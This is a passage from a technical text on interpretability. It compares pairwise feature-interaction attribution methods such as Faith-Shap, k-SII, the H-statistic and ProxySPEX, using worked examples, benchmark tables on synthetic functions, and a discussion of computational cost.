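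Tsai and colleagues constructed a counterexample with eleven workers. A worker alone produces nothing. In a larger group, each worker adds 1 to the output and each pair of workers subtracts 0.2. All eleven together therefore produce 11 − 55 · 0.2 = 0, and Shapley–Taylor gives every worker and every pair a score of 0. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.19, which is much closer to the actual effects of 1 and −0.2.

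Integrated Hessians have a separate problem with ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. For example, the two-unit network |x₁ + x₂| − 1 is linear on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, before computing the scores. This needs no retraining, but the scores are for the smoothed network rather than the original.

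### Eight known functions

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested pair scores on eight functions. Each dataset had eight features that took values between 0 and 1:

- additive: x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄
- one pair: x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄
- suppressor: 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃
- two pairs: 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅
- XOR: the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂, plus 0.5x₃
- three-way: 10x₁x₂x₃
- conditional: 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, and x₁ otherwise
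- correlated: the one-pair function, with a correlation between x₁ and x₃

Oh first computed the scores on the true functions, then on a random forest, XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees) and a small neural network, each trained on 3,000 noisy samples. If a function has k interacting pairs, precision is the share of the k highest-scoring pairs that actually interact. The averages in the table leave out the additive function, which has no interacting pairs.

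| Method | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| TreeSHAP interaction values | – | 0.906 | 0.912 | – |
| Oh's method | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| H-statistic (one ranking per dataset) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.152 |

k-SII makes no errors on the true functions, so its errors on the fitted models come from differences between the models and those functions. These differences can be small. The correct score for the pair in the one-pair function is 5(x₃ − ½)(x₄ − ½), which is only 0.01 at x₃ = 0.52 and x₄ = 0.6. On the fitted models, the largest k-SII score for a false pair averaged 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of the output, or about 0.03 for this function. A slight irregularity in the model can therefore outrank a true pair on some inputs.

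XOR is easier in this respect because the correct pair score is always ½ or −½, about one standard deviation of the output, if an input above 0.5 counts as high. When Oh averaged the scores over predictions, all three methods that score individual predictions ranked the true pairs first for every function and model, including XOR.

The H-statistic already ranks pairs over the whole dataset, yet its precision for the neural network was close to that of a random ranking, which would score between 0.04 and 0.11. A likely reason is that H² measures an interaction as a share of the variation in the pair's joint effect. For the true pair in the one-pair function, H² is only 1/7, because most of the variation in 5x₃x₄ comes from the separate effects of x₃ and x₄. If a fitted model contains a tiny accidental term such as 0.001(x₇ − ½)(x₈ − ½), and neither feature appears elsewhere, that pair has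 an H² of 1. This doesn't explain why the ranking for the random forest was perfect. Friedman and Popescu warn that an interaction with a high H² may have little influence on the model's predictions, and suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model instead.

Correlated features can also lead a model to learn interactions that the true function lacks. If x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁, the model can compute x₁x₂ instead of x₁² and be almost as accurate. A pair score that reflects this interaction describes the model correctly.

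Pair scores also depend on the choice of v. For the linear model x₁ − x₂ from the suppressor example, the pairwise difference is zero with any fixed baseline, so pair scores leave the map (4, −3) unchanged. With the conditional averages from that example, the difference is 1 − 0.42 − 0 + 0 = 0.58. This is wrong as a description of the model, which has no interaction, but it reflects x₂'s role as a suppressor variable.

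### Different mechanisms with the same pair score

A pair score measures the strength and sign of an interaction, but it can be the same for opposite kinds of logic. Oh's example uses two independent inputs, each high half the time, and a random background. OR outputs 1 if at least one input is high, and AND outputs 1 if both are.

| | OR, both inputs high | AND, x₁ high and x₂ low |
|---|---|---|
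| Both known | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only x₂ known | 1 | 0 |
| Neither known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise difference | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.125 | −0.375 |

The feature x₁ makes no difference in either case, because x₂ is enough by itself in the OR case and the low x₂ switches off the effect of x₁ in the AND case. The pair score and the Shapley value of x₁ are the same in both cases, and only the score of x₂ differs.

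Oh's method, localized case-based feature importance, identifies such cases without knowing which feature is the partner. It combines the input with a randomly drawn training sample, the background row, and runs the model in four states:

1. the full input,
2. the input with feature i taken from the background row,
3. the background row with feature i taken from the input,
4. the background row alone.

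Three differences, averaged over 100 or more background rows, describe how the feature acts. The standalone effect a is state 3 minus state 4, the in-context effect b is state 1 minus state 2, and the effect of the remaining features c is state 2 minus state 4. The quantity b − a is the pairwise difference between feature i and all the other features together.

The method then assigns one of six labels, applying the table's rules in order. An effect is negligible if it is at most a tenth of the output's standard deviation. The accuracies are for x₁ on fitted models, where the generating function determines the correct label.

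| Label | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | a and b are both negligible | not tested |
| Standalone | a and b are nearly equal | 0.97 |
| Reversed | a and b have opposite signs | 1.00 |
| Amplified | b is stronger than a | 0.98 |
| Redundant | b is weaker than a, and the remaining features make up at least half of the loss | 0.74 |
| Gated | b is weaker than a, and the remaining features do not make up for it | 0.76 |

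For x₁ in the example, a is 0.25 and b is 0 for both OR and AND. But c is 0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND, so the label is "redundant" for OR and "gated" for AND.

Overall accuracy was 0.86 to 0.88. Rules that used only the k-SII scores of x₁ and of the pair reached about 0.50 and got every redundant and gated case wrong. This is partly because of how Oh set up these rules, since always answering "redundant" would have got every redundant case right. When Oh added the total attribution of all other features, k-SII accuracy rose to between 0.88 and 0.91. Shapley scores therefore contain the information needed to assign the labels, but a pair score alone does not.

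Labels computed on fitted models matched those for the true functions in 95 per cent of cases. Many of these cases are probably easy, because most features in such functions have no effect. Macro-F1, which weights all labels equally, was 0.85 to 0.86.

The labels also depend on the background. For XOR at (1, 1) with a random background, a is 0 and b is −½, so both features are amplified. With a background of zeros, a is 1 and b is −1, so both are reversed.

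On four real datasets, Oh compared features with nearly equal SHAP values and found that 45 to 57 per cent of the comparisons involved different labels. In a model of medical insurance charges, for example, the other features strengthened the effect of smoking for people with a body mass index of 30 or more and weakened it for those below 30.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much single-feature explanations leave out. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature. For partial dependence, the curve is the model's average output at each value of the feature, and for SHAP it is the average attribution at each value. They then added up the curves and measured how much of the variance in the model's output the sum reproduced on new data.

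Their synthetic functions have the form

f = √(1 − τ) · A + √τ · H,

up to a constant factor. A is a sum of single-feature functions, H is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆, and both are rescaled to a variance of 1. The interaction strength τ ranged from 0 to 0.75.

If the features are independent and have a mean of zero, no additive explanation can reproduce any part of H. At a fixed value of x₁, the average of x₁x₂ is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is zero, so every single-feature curve for H is flat. The best additive predictor reproduces a share 1 − τ of the variance, which is a quarter at τ = 0.75 and zero for pure XOR.

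Shapley values can still find both XOR features despite this limit. For x₁x₂ with inputs of ±1, the two attributions in each map add up to the correct output. But at each value of a feature, its positive and negative scores cancel, so both curves are flat, and a person who knew only the curves could not predict the output.

Selbæk and Hammer warn against using the summed attributions of nearby samples to predict a new output as a way around this problem. Completeness fixes the sum for each sample, so an invented attribution map with the same total would predict the new output equally well.

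When features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves provably gives the best possible additive predictor. SHAP was slightly worse on all five designs, by 0.005 on average. On 13 real datasets, where features depend on each other, SHAP reproduced 80 per cent of the variance and partial dependence reproduced 70 per cent.

The rebuilt predictors were also used to classify the real outcomes. The AUROC was 0.895 for the SHAP curves, compared with 0.917 for the original models. Interactions therefore seem to matter far less in these datasets than in the XOR problem.

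Adding a curve for every pair would raise the limit and capture all of H, but not a product such as x₁x₂x₃. Selbæk and Hammer left pair curves out because most would be close to zero, and choosing which to keep would require fitting a new model.

### The cost of scoring every pair

A model with d features has d(d − 1)/2 pairs. An 8×8 image therefore has 2,016 pairs of pixels, and a full-size XAI-TRIS image, with 4,096 pixels, has 8,386,560. Removing each pair takes a separate run of the network. At 10,000 runs per second, the full-size image would take about 14 minutes in a single context, and averaging over many contexts would take many times longer. *SmoothHess* (2023), which proposes another pair score based on second derivatives, estimates that a full table for an ImageNet photograph would have about 10 billion entries.

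Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 samples with 500 features. Estimating the Shapley interaction index from 200 random draws would have taken about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians scaled better because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel. For decision trees, the running time of Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm grows only linearly with the number of features if the trees stay the same size.

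Screening can reduce the number of pairs to be scored. Oh's method first ranks single features by the size of b − a in each background row, then scores only the pairs among the top 12. With five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features, all ten true features always ranked in the top 12. The final ranking recovered 61 to 77 per cent of the true pairs. With 50 features, screening cut the time from 41 seconds to 4 without losing any accuracy.

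Recent methods for language models avoid listing all pairs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) searches for a small set of interactions that explains the model's outputs on masked inputs. It handles around 1,000 features and can find interactions among more than two features. In one document of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. However, it needs tens of thousands of model runs.

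*ProxySPEX* (Butler et al., 2025) finds interactions between features using about a tenth as many model runs as its predecessor, SPEX. It fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions from the trees. It reproduced the model's outputs about 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score single features.

ProxySPEX's gain in efficiency relies on a hierarchy in which larger interactions usually come with effects of their smaller parts. XOR is an exception. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 1 if a mask keeps exactly one feature and 0 otherwise. Over all four masks, the average output is ½ whether or not the first feature is present, so splitting on that feature alone doesn't improve a tree's fit. Random variation in the sampled masks may still cause the split, but an XOR pair would be a hard test for ProxySPEX.

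The assumption of few interactions is also a poor fit for pixels. In the full-size XOR images, each shape covers 256 pixels, so 65,536 pairs combine a pixel of the T with a pixel of the L. A shortlist of 12 pixels would miss almost all of them. Merging the pixels into 8×8 blocks would leave only 64 features and 2,016 pairs, but the map would be much coarser.

### Pairs in moving patterns

Pair scores for a single input can follow a moving pattern under the same conditions as single-feature scores, but a static table of pair scores can't. If the model is invariant to shifts and the baseline is constant, shifting the signal by one step moves the score for points 4 and 5 to points 5 and 6.

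Suppose ten points form a ring and the model adds up the products of all neighbouring values. If only points 4 and 5 equal 1, their pair scores 1 and the other 44 pairs score 0. Averaging over all ten shifts of this pattern gives 0.1 to each of the ten neighbouring pairs, so the average doesn't show where the pattern was in any one example. The H-statistic has the same limitation.

Averaging preserves the distance between the two points, so grouping pairs by distance would still show that neighbours interact. This fails if the two parts move independently, as two separate pulses in a time series might. Rotating an image also changes the direction from one part to the other.

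Movement can also create interactions when the pattern itself has none. The earlier template detector outputs the best match score for (1, 2, 1) at any position. Suppose the signal is zero except for a 2 at point 4 and a 3 at point 5. If the template were fixed at points 4 to 6, these values would contribute 2 and 6, and the pairwise difference would be 8 − 2 − 6 + 0 = 0. The moving detector also outputs 8 for both values together. But when only the first value is present, it centres the template on point 4 and outputs 4 instead of 2. The pairwise difference is then 8 − 4 − 6 + 0 = −2. A non-zero pair score on moving patterns may therefore come from the search for a position, even if the class depends on a single additive pattern.
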